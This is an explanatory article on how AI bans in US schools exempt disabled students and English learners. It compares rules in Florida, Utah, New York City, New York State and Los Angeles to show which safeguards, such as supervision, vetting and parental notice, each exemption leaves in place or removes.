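# Exempting disabled people and language learners from AI restrictions without removing their safeguards

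## Why AI restrictions exempt disabled people and language learners

Rules that limit the use of AI often exempt disabled people and people who are still learning the local language, because a ban can make it much harder for them to communicate. For example, an American school might ban generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images or speech. In one classroom, a ten-year-old girl who cannot speak picks words on a tablet with her eyes, and the software guesses the rest of the phrase and says it aloud. A boy the same age, who arrived from Honduras six weeks ago, follows lessons through a translation app on a school laptop. If the ban covered both children, the girl could say much less in conversation and the boy would miss most of what the teacher says.

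Merod (2026) reported in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* that Los Angeles, the country's second-largest school district, had cut off all students from generative AI platforms for the 2026–27 school year. The same week, New York City announced a moratorium that affects nearly 600,000 students, according to Klein (2026) in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*.

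A *restriction* is a rule that bans or limits the use of AI by a group of people. An *exemption* is a clause that lifts all or part of the restriction for certain people or uses. It can be based on status (any student with a disability plan) or on use (any tool that reads text aloud). An *exempted user* is someone the clause allows to use AI that others may not. A *safeguard* is any protection against harm from an AI tool, such as supervision, monitoring, vetting, human review, notice to parents, or limits on what the tool can do.

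### Old tools and new ones

Federal law defines an assistive technology device as "any item, piece of equipment, or product system" used to increase, maintain or improve what a disabled child can do. This covers rubber pencil grips as well as screen readers. The definition is based on the device's function for the child and doesn't address whether it contains AI or how well it works.

For a long time this mattered little, because most assistive software performed narrow tasks. A conventional text-to-speech program reads aloud words that somebody else wrote. It may mispronounce a name, but it does not add to the text. Generative AI composes its output, which can be fluent but wrong, and the person relying on it may have no easy way to tell.

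Many current tools fall between these extremes. Education International's *Keeping humanity at the center*, an opinion piece on the website of the global teachers' union federation, describes students with cerebral palsy and autism who write with eye-tracking devices. These students once selected each letter, but the software now uses context to predict the next word and complete phrases. The added speed helps because a child who needs minutes to form a sentence has usually missed her turn to speak. But some of the words now come from the software, and she has to notice when they aren't the ones she meant. Machine translation puts the boy in a harder position, because he reads sentences that software composed and doesn't yet know enough English to check them against the original.

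A tool can be both assistive and generative, and a software update can make an old speech device generative without the school buying anything.

### What disability law requires

Three federal laws stand behind the girl's device.

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) entitles every eligible child to a free appropriate public education. A team that includes school staff and the child's parents sets out a plan for that education in an Individualized Education Program (IEP). The U.S. Department of Education's *Myths and Facts Surrounding Assistive Technology Devices and Services* (2024) explains that the team must consider whether the child needs assistive technology each time it writes, reviews or revises the plan. If the child needs a device to receive an appropriate education, the district must provide, maintain and pay for it, even if the district lacks funds. The district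 must also provide related services, including training for the child, the family and teachers when they need it. A school that enforced its AI ban against a speech device included in a child's IEP would be violating the plan.

The IDEA does not give a child a right to a particular product. Her IEP team has discretion over the type of device, and the U.S. Department of Education describes the standard as "meaningful educational benefit". If a device without AI prediction meets that standard for her, the district may offer that one. Whether it does depends on the child, and her diagnosis alone is not enough to tell.

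The same guidance lists as a myth that a district's IT department must approve every assistive device. The IEP team determines what the child needs, with IT as a partner to consult. The guidance also states that the IDEA does not require a formal assistive technology evaluation before a child receives a device. Both positions are sensible for simple devices such as pencil grips, but they leave a gap for software that composes sentences and sends a child's words to a company's servers. A team can correctly decide that a child needs a tool while nobody examines what the tool does with her data. The guidance does not forbid that examination. Where a family's own device connects to the school network, the department suggests that the school and the parents agree on who installs and updates security software.

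The team may not know the tools well either. For *Students With Disabilities* (2025), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, visited eight school districts. Staff in all eight named limited knowledge of assistive technology as a key challenge, and some said the technology changes too fast for them to keep up. GAO also noted that little is known about how districts carry out their duty to consider assistive technology.

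Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers more students than the IDEA. It forbids disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including every public school district, and protects students whose impairment substantially limits a major life activity, even if they need no special education. Such a student typically has a *504 plan*, which sets out accommodations. Schools must meet these students' needs as adequately as those of other students. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, 7.5 million students received services under the IDEA in 2022–23, and another 1.6 million were covered only by Section 504 in 2020–21. Section 504 does not require schools to consider assistive technology at every review, as the IDEA does, so a student may depend on a tool that is not in the plan, and an exemption that covers only tools named in a plan will exclude that student.

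Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) adds the duty that best fits the girl's situation. Public schools must communicate as effectively with students who have hearing, vision or speech disabilities as with other students, and must provide the necessary aids for free. *Frequently Asked Questions on Effective Communication*, published in 2014 by the U.S. Departments of Justice and Education, states that this is a separate test, so a district that satisfies the IDEA may still owe the student more under Title II. It cites *K.M. v. Tustin Unified School District*, a federal appeals case that arose from a request for word-for-word live captions in class.

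Title II also requires schools to give "primary consideration" to the student's own preference, as Samuels (2014) noted when the guidance came out. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a right to a chosen product, but it falls short of one because the school may substitute an equally effective aid. The school may also refuse an aid that would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter its program.

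The ADA's regulations also let a public body impose legitimate safety requirements, provided that it bases them on actual risks and not on speculation or stereotypes about disabled people. A school can therefore require the girl's speech software to pass a privacy review, but it can't keep the software from her because of a general feeling that disabled children shouldn't use chatbots.

### What the law requires for English learners

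The boy's claim rests on a different law. He is an *English learner*, a student whom the school has identified as needing support because he is still learning English. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. According to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *The Rights of Students Who are English Learners* (2025), the federal government told school districts in 1970 that this required them to give English learners an equal educational opportunity, and the Supreme Court confirmed that reading in *Lau v. Nichols* in 1974. The case concerned Chinese-speaking students in San Francisco whom the schools taught in English without extra help. Teaching them the same way as other students was not equal treatment if they could not understand the lessons.

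Later that year Congress passed the Equal Educational Opportunities Act, which requires schools to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers that keep students from participating equally. Articles of Education's *Education Dept Scraps English Learner Teaching Rules* (2025) names the act and Title VI as the basis of the duty to serve these students, and cites a 1981 appeals case, *Castañeda v. Pickard*, for the test of whether a school has done enough. Under that test, a program must rest on sound educational theory, receive real resources from the school, and prove effective after a fair trial.

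Under the federal advice summarized in *Trump Admin. Quietly Rescinds Guidance on English Learners' Rights* (Najarro, 2025), schools must identify English learners promptly, run a sound and adequately staffed language program, and let these students take a meaningful part in everything the school offers.

None of this mentions translation apps. Federal law gives the boy no individual plan comparable to an IEP, so he may have no document that requires his teachers to allow his app. The school could replace the app with a bilingual aide and translated worksheets, and he would have little ground for complaint. But it can't take the app away without replacing it. It also can't rely on the app alone, because an app is not a staffed language program.

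His protection has also become harder to enforce. The Education Department withdrew its main guidance on English learners in August 2025. In July 2026 it rescinded its Title VI rules on disparate impact, which had covered policies that are neutral on paper but harm one group much more than others. EducationCounsel (2026), a policy consultancy, explains that a policy with a significant disparate impact broke those rules if it served no legitimate purpose, or if an alternative that worked at least as well would do less harm. An AI ban with no exception for translation would have been an obvious policy to challenge, because adding the exception would serve the same purpose with less harm to English learners. *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the department now counts such a policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

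In October 2026 the Education and Justice departments declared seven guidance documents from 2015 to 2023 "not enforceable", according to Modan (2026), in *Trump administration*. The disability guidance of 2014 and 2024 falls outside those years. The statutes and *Lau* still bind schools, but federal investigators are now less likely to object if a district leaves English learners out of its exemption, so whoever drafts the clause can't rely on them to catch the omission.

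### Need does not remove risk

Schools restrict AI because the tools make errors, collect data about children, and can do the work that a student was supposed to learn from. Another reason is that some students form attachments to the tools, especially to *companion chatbots*, which companies design to act as a friend, partner or source of emotional support.

The girl's need for her device is a good reason to let her use it, but the device could still predict her meaning incorrectly, she could stop learning to build her own sentences, and the record of her eye movements could be insecure. The boy's translations could also be wrong, however much he needs them. An exemption settles only who may use the tool, so the concerns about what the tool does in use, which led to the restriction, still need to be addressed separately.

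Some of those reasons will turn out not to apply to exempted students. For example, a child is unlikely to form a romantic attachment to software that only reads a set page aloud. Other reasons may apply more strongly. Education International cites a finding by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, that 73% of students with disabilities had held back-and-forth conversations with AI, compared with 63% of students without a disability plan. It also reports that 57% of students with a plan said using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. These self-reports don't establish harm, but they are evidence against assuming that exempted students are little affected by the risks that prompted the ban.

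A serious objection to adding safeguards is that every check is also an obstacle. In LAist's *What LAUSD students with disabilities need to know about the ban*, Denise Marshall, who heads a national group of special education advocates, said that phone restrictions may be a barrier because families must go through a process to assert a right that ought to be automatic. A form to sign, a review to wait for and a teacher to ask can together amount to a refusal. Checks do burden families, but that is more a reason to shift the work to someone else than to drop the checks. For example, a district can vet a speech app once for everyone who will use it.

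### Three outcomes

For each of the two children, a restriction can end in exclusion, in access with safeguards, or in access without them.

Advocates fear exclusion most, but clear cases have been hard to find. EdSurge's *Amid School Techlash, Accessibility Advocates Worry About Exclusion* (May 2026) had not found a student whom the new screen-time laws had blocked from an assistive device. That was before the big-city AI bans of September, and it leaves out students who are allowed an accommodation but don't use it. One Los Angeles freshman with ADHD told LAist that her IEP lets her use music to calm down, but that she had not done so since the phone ban began and would be scared to do it without asking. In Michigan Public's *Screens are leaving schools fast* (2026), a ninth grader with dyslexia has an IEP that allows her to take notes on her phone, but she feels singled out when she asks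 for it, and some of her teachers don't know about the accommodation.

The same phone ban is a small working example of access with safeguards. A sixth grader named Faith controls her cochlear implant from her phone and uses apps that turn speech into text. Her school gave her a pouch that she can open herself, while her classmates' pouches stay locked until a staff member opens them. Faith understands that her permission has limits. "I can't just open YouTube," she told LAist. Students qualify for the exception only if their IEP describes a specific need for the device.

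Access without safeguards is the easiest of the three to produce by accident. Merod reported that before its ban, Los Angeles let students use only approved generative AI tools, and only if they were at least 13, had completed lessons in digital citizenship and had reviewed the district's use policy. If a district with rules like these replaces them with a ban and adds one line exempting students with disabilities and English learners, those students can use AI without the old conditions unless someone writes them into the exemption or another policy still imposes them. The two ten-year-olds would have been too young to use these tools under the old rules, but under the new ones they could, without anyone intending it, be the only children in the class with access to a general-purpose chatbot.

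## Reading a rule to see which safeguards the exemption removes

How much protection exempted students lose depends on the wording of the exemption. Some clauses switch off a whole policy, while others switch off a few numbered paragraphs and leave the rest in force. Anyone with the text can work out which safeguards go:

1. Collect the rule itself, note its date, and add any law or policy that it relies on. A press release is a poor substitute, though sometimes nothing else exists.
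2. List every safeguard. Some sit in odd places: a definition can limit what a tool may do, and a condition on permitted use, such as "under teacher supervision", is a safeguard too.
3. Find the exemption and copy out exactly what it switches off.
4. Mark each safeguard as kept, removed or unclear. Do this separately for disabled students and English learners, because different sentences often cover them.
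5. Send the unclear items to the office that wrote the rule and ask for a written answer.

"Kept" means that the safeguard still applies to exempted use, under this rule or another one. "Removed" means that exempted use is allowed without it. "Unclear" means that the text supports both readings or doesn't address the point. The list leaves out the ban itself, because the purpose of the exemption is to lift it.

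Some safeguards should be removed, so a mark of "removed" is not in itself a criticism. The girl with the eye-tracking tablet uses it to talk at lunch and at home, and a teacher who had to supervise every use would hear all her conversations. The marks show which safeguards the exemption removes so that somebody can decide whether it should remove them.

The girl with the speech software and the boy with the translation app are good test cases for real rules. Both are ten, which puts them below every grade limit discussed here. This section assumes that her IEP lists the software and that he has no disability plan.

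### Florida: conditions joined by "or"

Florida never enacted its rule, but the text is short enough to take apart completely.

On March 4, 2026, the Florida Senate (2026) was debating SB 482, a broad AI bill, when Senator Erin Grall moved a total ban. Schools could not have used AI instructional tools before grade 6 or given students access to them, and the amendment contained no exception for disability or language. The Florida Senate adopted a substitute from Senator Leek instead. It forbade access before grade 6 unless the use was:

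- directed and supervised by school personnel;
- needed to translate for an English learner or to give similar help; or
- needed to support a student with a documented disability, for example as assistive technology.

Because of the "or", any one of these is enough. A fifth grader with no disability who speaks fluent English could use an AI reading tutor only while staff directed and supervised the work. The boy's app would qualify as translation and the girl's software as assistive technology, so the bill would not have required anyone to supervise either child, though a teacher could still choose to.

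The rule would need a separate sentence requiring supervision of exempted students. Changing "or" to "and" would not fix this, because a student would then have to be both disabled and an English learner to use AI at all.

The exemption does not affect the other safeguards, because they are in separate subsections that apply to every student. Before a student receives log-in details for a tool, the school must tell the parents what the tool is for and how students will use it. Parents may opt out, and a public school must then offer an alternative activity without penalty. Parents may also see the child's account, either through read-only access or within 30 days of a written request.

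These protections are weaker for the two children than they look. The duty to notify depends on log-in details, so a translation feature that works without an account might never trigger it. The notice requirement does not specify a language, which matters to a family that arrived from Honduras six weeks ago. The bill also does not require anyone to keep transcripts. If the boy's parents suspected that the app had garbled a lesson, they might find no record in his account of what it had told him.

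The definition of an AI instructional tool is another safeguard. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), written for a later version of the bill, defines it as a tool that companies have not designed, marketed or configured to simulate friendship or meet a student's social needs. The exemption covers only instructional tools, so a school could not use it to bring in a companion chatbot. However, the bill's separate rules for companion chatbots, including the reminders to take a break, do not apply to instructional tools. If a speech or translation product gradually acquired a friendly personality, someone would have to notice that it no longer met the definition.

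The bill failed twice in the House. SB 482 passed the Senate 35–2, according to AI Law Wiki's *Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026* (2026), but FSU College of Law's *AI Governance* records that it did not advance in the House. Governor Ron DeSantis then called a special session, and the Senate took up a new version, SB 2-D, with the same three conditions and the same "or". The Senate passed it 37–1 on April 28, with only Grall opposed, according to Costeines's *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (2026). The House speaker said his chamber did not plan to consider the bill because nobody had filed it before the session started, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Session Won’t Include AI, Vaccine Bills* (2026). The tracker BillSponsor's *Florida Senate Bill 2* (2026) lists SB 2-D as having failed in the House the next day.

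### Utah: an exemption from named limits

The Utah Legislature did enact its rule, *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026), also known as HB 273, which took effect on July 1, 2026. The exemption is narrower than Florida's, and a cross-reference defines its scope.

The law requires a district to check any technology it issues to students before a school uses it. The technology must have significant educational value, be safe for children's physical, cognitive and emotional development, and comply with student privacy law, among other tests. The law also sets limits by grade. In grades 4 to 6 of elementary school, students may use the technology only under direct teacher supervision and for a defined academic purpose. They may not take it home, and the school must filter their internet access. A separate section requires a state model policy on AI. Under that policy, teachers may use student-facing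 AI only if the district has approved it, and must notify parents in writing when they use generative AI in class.

The exemption begins, "The frameworks described in Subsection (5)(d) do not apply to", and the list that follows includes "instructional technology use consistent with a student's IEP or 504 plan". Subsection (5)(d) contains only the grade-level limits, so for the girl the exemption removes supervision and the ban on taking the device home. The vetting standard and everything in the AI section still apply.

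She clearly needs to take her voice home with her, but it is less clear why she should lose the internet filter. She loses it because the clause removes the whole subsection, which contains both the filter and the limits that would have harmed her. The federal Children's Internet Protection Act may still require the school to filter her access, but HB 273 does not.

Some of the remaining safeguards fit her badly. The vetting standard is built around learning outcomes, but the main value of her device may be that it lets her tell someone she feels ill. The model AI policy must also forbid students to use generative AI for academic work unless an educator authorizes it for a specific instructional purpose, with no exception for an IEP. Her tablet completes phrases, so she arguably needs that permission whenever she writes an assignment. Federal law requires the school to follow her IEP, but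 a substitute teacher who has read only the district's AI policy could take the tablet away in good faith.

The vetting duty is also limited to technology that the district issues. If her parents bought the tablet, that provision would not require the district to vet it.

HB 273 has no exemption for English learners, so the boy keeps every safeguard. In fifth grade he can use the app while his teacher supervises, but he can't take the school laptop home to translate his homework. If his younger sister were in second grade, she would face a near-total ban on classroom screen time. The law defines screen time as use that involves no instruction, guidance or interaction with school staff, so using the app to translate between her and her teacher may fall outside the ban. Using it alone to read a worksheet would probably fall under the ban.

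In Utah, anyone applying the procedure also needs the district's own policy. The state board had to post its model policy before December 1, 2026, and districts have until July 1, 2027 to adopt it or an amended version. An amended version needs only a grade-level framework with a similar structure, so the limits and the exemption could differ between districts.

### New York City: an exemption from the whole policy

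New York City bans student-facing generative AI (tools that students use directly) from 2-K, its classes for two-year-olds, through grade 8. According to the New York City Public Schools policy page, "this policy does not apply to assistive technology" that a student in any grade receives through an IEP or 504 plan, or to the screen time that goes with it. Disabled students and English learners also "will continue to have access to other necessary tools".

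The first of those sentences covers the girl, and it exempts her speech software from all of "this policy," which includes more than the AI ban. The policy also calls for sparing use of individual screens in class, with direct teacher supervision and for a clear instructional purpose, and it recommends no more than 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5.

The city may well have meant to lift only the time limit, but the sentence it published also lifts the supervision requirement. In the NYC Mayor's Office transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), the mayor's education adviser, Ailish Brady, gave eye-tracking software as an example and said that students who type with it would have all the time they need, but she did not mention supervision.

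The boy depends on the other sentence, which promises access but does not waive any rules. On a literal reading, he may have his translation app, but the supervision rule and the 30-minute recommendation still apply to him. A child who needs translation in every lesson would use up 30 minutes before lunch. Translation is not among the page's listed exceptions to the screen-time limits, but elsewhere the page describes the policy as limiting only unnecessary use. In its press release, NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the city promises "exceptions to the policy" for both disabled students and multilingual learners, which suggests that it meant to treat them the same way. It is therefore unclear whether either safeguard applies to him, and who decides that a tool outside a plan is "necessary".

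#### Software review

The city must approve any tool through a process called ERMA (Enterprise Request Management Application) before a school can use it with a child. The exemption does not remove this safeguard. State law separately requires vendors to sign an agreement on how they handle student information, and a city school policy cannot waive state law. Brady's example for English learners, a translation app called "Hello!" that the education department created, had been through ERMA.

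But ERMA covers only data privacy and security. The city has committed to building the capacity to check for algorithmic bias, equity and instructional effectiveness. The press release promised an "exhaustive review" of all technology, including evidence that it helps students learn. Such a promise belongs on the list as a safeguard that does not exist yet. Until it does, a translation app that keeps the boy's data secure and private could pass even if it mistranslates his science lessons.

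The missing review affects exempted students most. The ban keeps other children in the lower grades away from generative tools while the city works out how to evaluate them, but the girl and the boy are already using the tools.

#### Safeguards attached to permitted use

The city has a second set of safeguards for high school students in its five AI pilots. These students work under a trained educator's direct supervision and within weekly time limits, the school notifies their families, and the city plans to evaluate the pilots. These protections apply only in the pilots, so they do not cover a student's use of AI as assistive technology. A tenth grader could write for 15 minutes a week with an approved pilot tool under supervision, while a disabled classmate used generative software all day without that supervision. That may be the right result if the classmate needs the software to write,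 but a reader who looked only at the ban would miss the difference.

The same is true of AI literacy. All high school students must take two 45-minute lessons a year, which the press release describes as helping them think critically about AI "before they begin to rely on it". The policy page requires no similar lessons in the lower grades, where the ban is supposed to make them unnecessary, but the ten-year-old girl already relies on AI.

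Her parents will at least know about the software, because they sit on her IEP team. The page describes no similar way for the boy's parents to find out. It includes a promise to notify families whose children join a pilot or a career program, but not families whose children use an exempted tool.

#### Switched-off features

An exemption can also fail to restore the tools a ban removed. City officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 products, but Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* reported that they had not named all of them. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) pointed out that some translation and read-aloud tools now run on generative AI. If the city switches off a product's AI for everyone, an exempted student may be entitled to a feature that is no longer available. Neither the policy page nor the press conference explains whether schools can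 turn it back on for one child.

### Does New York's companion chatbot ban bind exempted students?

The press release contains one sentence on companion chatbots: "Companion chatbots will be prohibited across all grades." That ban covers more grades than the moratorium, which stops at grade 8. Whether the chatbot ban applies to exempted students is harder to determine than anything else in these rules.

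BetaNYC, a civic technology group that reviewed the announcement clause by clause, concluded that the ban has no exemption. There is a good case for this reading because the sentence stating the ban is separate from the moratorium, and the city attached no pilot or supervised route to the ban. The policy page also supports this reading, since it separately reserves counseling, crisis intervention and therapeutic support for qualified staff.

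The case against rests on the city's own wording. A few paragraphs after the chatbot sentence, the press release grants disabled students and multilingual learners exceptions "to the policy", without limiting them to the moratorium. The policy page does not mention companion chatbots, but it states that the city must provide any technology that an IEP or 504 plan requires, regardless of the city's AI policies.

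This question won't come up for most students, because a speech device is not a companion. But suppose an autistic 14-year-old's IEP team wants him to practice conversation with a chatbot that has a friendly persona. Under BetaNYC's reading, he couldn't use one, but under the policy page, the city must provide it once the team writes it into his plan. The city probably meant the ban to cover everyone, but it has published nothing that settles this, so the right mark is "unclear".

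The press release and the policy page also don't define "companion chatbot." Gizmodo's *New York City Bans AI From Elementary Schools* took the term to mean chatbots that claim to offer emotional and mental support. That definition would not cover a general-purpose assistant that a lonely student treats as a friend. The education department could fix both problems by adding two sentences to its policy page, one defining the term and one stating whether the ban applies to tools in a plan.

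### New York State: an exemption for teaching

State legislators are considering their own ban on most AI in classrooms below grade 9, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A09190* (2025). The bill makes exceptions for diagnostic uses and for "explicit instruction interventions for students with disabilities".

An explicit instruction intervention is a way of teaching, such as a structured program for a child who struggles to read. The girl's tablet lets her speak but doesn't teach her, so a strict reader could conclude that the exemption does not cover it. LegiPlex describes the bill's definition of AI as broad enough to include any machine-based system that uses algorithms or machine learning to make decisions, so her word prediction could well fall under the ban. On that strict reading, the exemption would not protect her, though her IEP still would under federal law.

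The bill does not help the boy, because the exceptions LegiPlex lists do not include English learners. LegiPlex's summary also does not mention supervision, vetting or notice for the uses that remain legal, only guidance from the state education commissioner.

LegiPlex lists no action on the bill after its referral on November 3, 2025. If the bill does not pass before the 2025–26 session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

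### Los Angeles: a ban with no published exemption

The procedure stops at its first step in Los Angeles because the district does not seem to have published a rule. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reported that senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority, and that school board members learned of it at a committee meeting on September 2. The official page for that meeting, *Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee* (LAUSD Board of Education, 2026), does not contain the text of a moratorium. Neither Blume nor Merod mentions an exception for disabled students or English learners.

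Dale explained in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that, on district Chromebooks, a web filter called Lightspeed blocks any site or app it classes as an AI tool, and that tablets have a comparable filter. The block also works on a student's own device if the student signs in with a district profile. Whether the girl can speak at school may therefore depend on how a filtering company has classified her app.

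The district's separate screen-time policy, as LAist describes it, exempts use that an IEP or 504 plan requires. That lets a disabled first grader use a tablet when classmates may not. It does not unblock an AI app on the tablet, so it does not supply the missing exception for AI. The gap could affect many children, since LAist also reports that the district provides more than 3,000 students with assistive devices, such as iPads that read text aloud.

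Federal law still requires the district to provide what an IEP calls for, so staff may well be unblocking tools for individual students. If they are, the district has an unwritten exemption, with no text to show whether its old conditions on age, training and policy review still apply to those students or whether anyone has vetted the tools. A parent or teacher in Los Angeles should ask the district for the exemption and its conditions in writing.

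### The results for the two children

| Rule | Safeguard | Girl with speech software in her IEP | Boy with a translation app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida SB 482 (not enacted) | Staff supervision | Removed | Removed |
| | Notice to parents | Kept, if the tool needs a log-in | Kept, if the tool needs a log-in |
| | Parental opt-out and account access | Kept | Kept |
| | No companion features | Kept | Kept |
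| Utah HB 273 (in force) | Vetting of district-issued technology | Kept | Kept |
| | Direct teacher supervision | Removed | Kept |
| | Internet filter | Removed, though federal law may require one | Kept |
| | District approval of AI tools and written notice to parents | Kept | Kept |
| New York City policy (in force) | Privacy and security review | Kept | Kept |
| | Review for bias and effectiveness | Does not exist yet | Does not exist yet |
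| | Direct teacher supervision of screen use | Removed | Unclear |
| | Recommended screen-time limit | Removed | Unclear |
| | Ban on companion chatbots | Unclear | Unclear |
| New York bill A9190 (pending) | None in the published summary | Exemption may not cover her software | No exemption |
| Los Angeles moratorium (in force) | Earlier age limit, course and policy review | Unclear: no published exemption | Unclear: no published exemption |

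The girl loses supervision more often than any other safeguard. In Florida and Utah, and probably in New York City, she loses it because of how the drafters arranged the text, and none of the three rules replaces it. The boy's results vary more. Florida would have exempted him from supervision altogether, Utah gives him no exemption, and New York City promises him a tool without setting the terms.

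### Changes since September

As of October 28, New York City had not clarified its exemption, and its policy page still carried the same wording. An advisory coalition of students, parents, educators and others is due to recommend changes in April 2027. The Los Angeles committee next meets on December 9 and has meetings scheduled through April 2027.

An outside company may change what Los Angeles students can use before the district does. In *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*, Yu (2026) reported in November that the district was reviewing Google's announced plan to stop schools from using its search engine unless they opt in to AI. If the district opts in, it will have to find another way to keep AI from the students it has banned from using it. If it refuses, every student will lose Google search, including those who need AI for access. A supplier can therefore change an exempted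 student's tools and protections even when the district's rule stays the same. Anyone who keeps a table like the one above should recheck it when a major product changes, as well as when the rule does.

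## Deciding who is exempt and for which uses

An exemption can depend on the student's status, the tool's use, or both. Many clauses combine the two. Florida's bill, for instance, required both a documented disability and a use that supported the student. The choice determines how many students the exemption covers and how much AI each of them can use.

### Exemption by status

Schools already know which students have an IEP or a 504 plan and which are English learners. If the exemption is based on that status, teachers can apply it from a class list without arguing over whether a spelling tool counts as generative AI, and families don't have to prove the same need twice.

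A student's status as disabled or a language learner is a poor guide to what the student needs. Suppose a sixth grader with dyslexia needs only to have her textbooks read aloud. If the rule exempts "students with an IEP or 504 plan", she may also use a general-purpose chatbot to write her book report. A classmate with a 504 plan for asthma could do the same. Neither dyslexia nor asthma is a reason to lift the district's restriction on sixth graders using that chatbot.

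"English learner" is just as broad. It covers the newly arrived boy with the translation app, and also a student who has chatted in English with friends for years but still writes it poorly. Students can also lose the label while they still need help. In New York City, 17.3% of English learners tested out of the category in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Department of Education* chapter of the mayor's management report. A student who passes the test in spring could lose her translation app when she starts high school biology.

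### Exemption by use

Exempting specific uses of AI keeps the exemption close to the reason for it. The sixth grader can have her books read aloud while the chatbot stays blocked. Students with no formal plan can benefit too, and nobody has to reveal a disability to qualify.

*3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, supports the recent restrictions and argues that exceptions for beneficial uses are feasible. It distinguishes "narrow" AI, built on vetted content and used as part of good teaching, from "wide" use of general-purpose chatbots. It counts assistive technology and real-time translation as promising narrow uses. But translation fits that definition poorly. The boy's app has a narrow task, but its content isn't vetted because it will translate whatever he types.

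The boundary is also hard to enforce. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that generative AI is difficult to separate from older software, and that even predictive text in messages now sometimes runs on it. He expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" involving features the policy's writers hadn't considered. Kelly Clancy, who leads a group called Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, replied that it is "a lazy argument" to give up on bans because AI is in everything. Unclear cases don't justify abandoning a rule, but someone has to decide them, and a teacher in the middle of a lesson is badly placed to do so. A district that exempts by use should name the person who decides and set a deadline for decisions.

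Often one product does both jobs, such as an app that reads a page aloud and has a chat box beside the text. The district can switch off the chat box if the supplier allows it, or buy a plainer product if not. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, thinks districts can switch off the most problematic features. Relying on the teacher to notice when a student is using the chat box is the weakest option, because a chat window and a page of text look much alike from the front of the room.

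Even if the switches worked perfectly, a list of uses couldn't settle every case. The same app might also summarize text. For a student with an intellectual disability, a shorter and simpler version may be the only way to follow the lesson. The sixth grader with dyslexia understands the book once she hears it, so a summary would replace the reading her teacher assigned. Only someone who knows both the student and the assignment can tell whether a summary makes the material accessible or does the student's work.

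### What an IEP team decides and writes down

For a child with an IEP, the IEP team makes this decision. The IDEA does not prescribe how the team should consider assistive technology. A sensible team starts with what the child has to do at school and can't do now, then asks whether a tool would let her do it. If the team is unsure, it lets her try one. If she needs the tool, the team lists it in her IEP with her special education, related services or supplementary aids. The team also decides whether she needs to take it home.

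The plan can set limits as well as grant access. *K-12 Education Technology, Including AI* (2026), a position paper from the National Center for Learning Disabilities (NCLD), says a team may decide that a student needs a device full-time, part-time or for an allotted time. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, New York City's policy page, Chancellor Kamar Samuels likewise lets the IEP or 504 team decide both the technology and the screen time that goes with it.

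The scope of the exemption therefore depends heavily on how the team words the entry. The plan for the girl who speaks through her tablet might specify "an eye-tracking speech device with phrase prediction, for all communication at school and at home". The sixth grader's might specify "text-to-speech for reading in all subjects". Neither entry allows a chatbot. A plan that allows "AI tools as needed" permits any AI tool for any task, so the student is again exempt by status rather than for particular uses.

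Teams also have to decide whether the plan should name a function or a product. If it names a product, the staff who run the web filter know exactly what to unblock, but next year's version may do much more than the team approved. A description of the function stays valid longer, but the filter staff have to guess which products it covers. It is better to put the function in the plan and the current product in an attachment, so that the school can change the attachment without giving the child a new kind of tool.

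*Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026), which the Educating All Learners Alliance wrote with the think tank New America, recommends that educators consider whether a tool supports or undermines the goals in the student's plan before adopting it. If one of the girl's goals is to build her own sentences, phrase prediction could work against it in a writing lesson and still be what she needs at lunch. The team can record that difference.

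The paper also calls for involving special education directors and families in choosing tools. It gives an example from Franklin Township, Indiana, where the technology team unexpectedly turned off a tool that students with disabilities were using. Whoever controls the filter can override a team's decision without knowing about it.

IEP teams are well placed to make this decision, but they can still make it badly. The Educating All Learners Alliance cites surveys by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which only 22% of teachers had formal training on AI risks and data privacy, while 57% of special education teachers had used AI to help develop IEPs or 504 plans. A team that accepts a generic, AI-drafted sentence about technology could grant a much broader exemption than it intended.

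Students also don't always receive everything their plans require. At a New York City Council hearing in January 2025, an education official testified that 23,906 students, or 12.9% of those with IEPs, had missed at least one mandated program or service the year before, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Data on students with IEPs and not receiving mandated services* (2025). These figures cover programs and services such as speech therapy, and they don't show how often students failed to receive assistive technology. Still, if students can get an exemption only through their plans, any delay in the plan will also hold up the exemption.

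### Who decides for an English learner?

Schools identify English learners, place them in a language program and test their English, but no equivalent team has a legal duty to go through a student's school day with the parents and decide which tools the student needs.

New York City promised exceptions for multilingual learners, but Samuels does not name anyone to grant them. If the boy also had a disability, an IEP team could at least discuss his translation app, because the IDEA requires the team to consider the language needs of a child who is still learning English.

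Relying on the existing language program would be risky. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Education's Compliance with Regulations* found failures in how the city identified, placed and served English learners. A significant share of the students in its sample did not get required courses. Having an IEP has not always guaranteed services either. In 2023, Chalkbeat's *64% of NYC's bilingual special education students didn't get all of their services last year* reported that the state had put the city on a corrective action plan, partly because of a shortage of bilingual staff.

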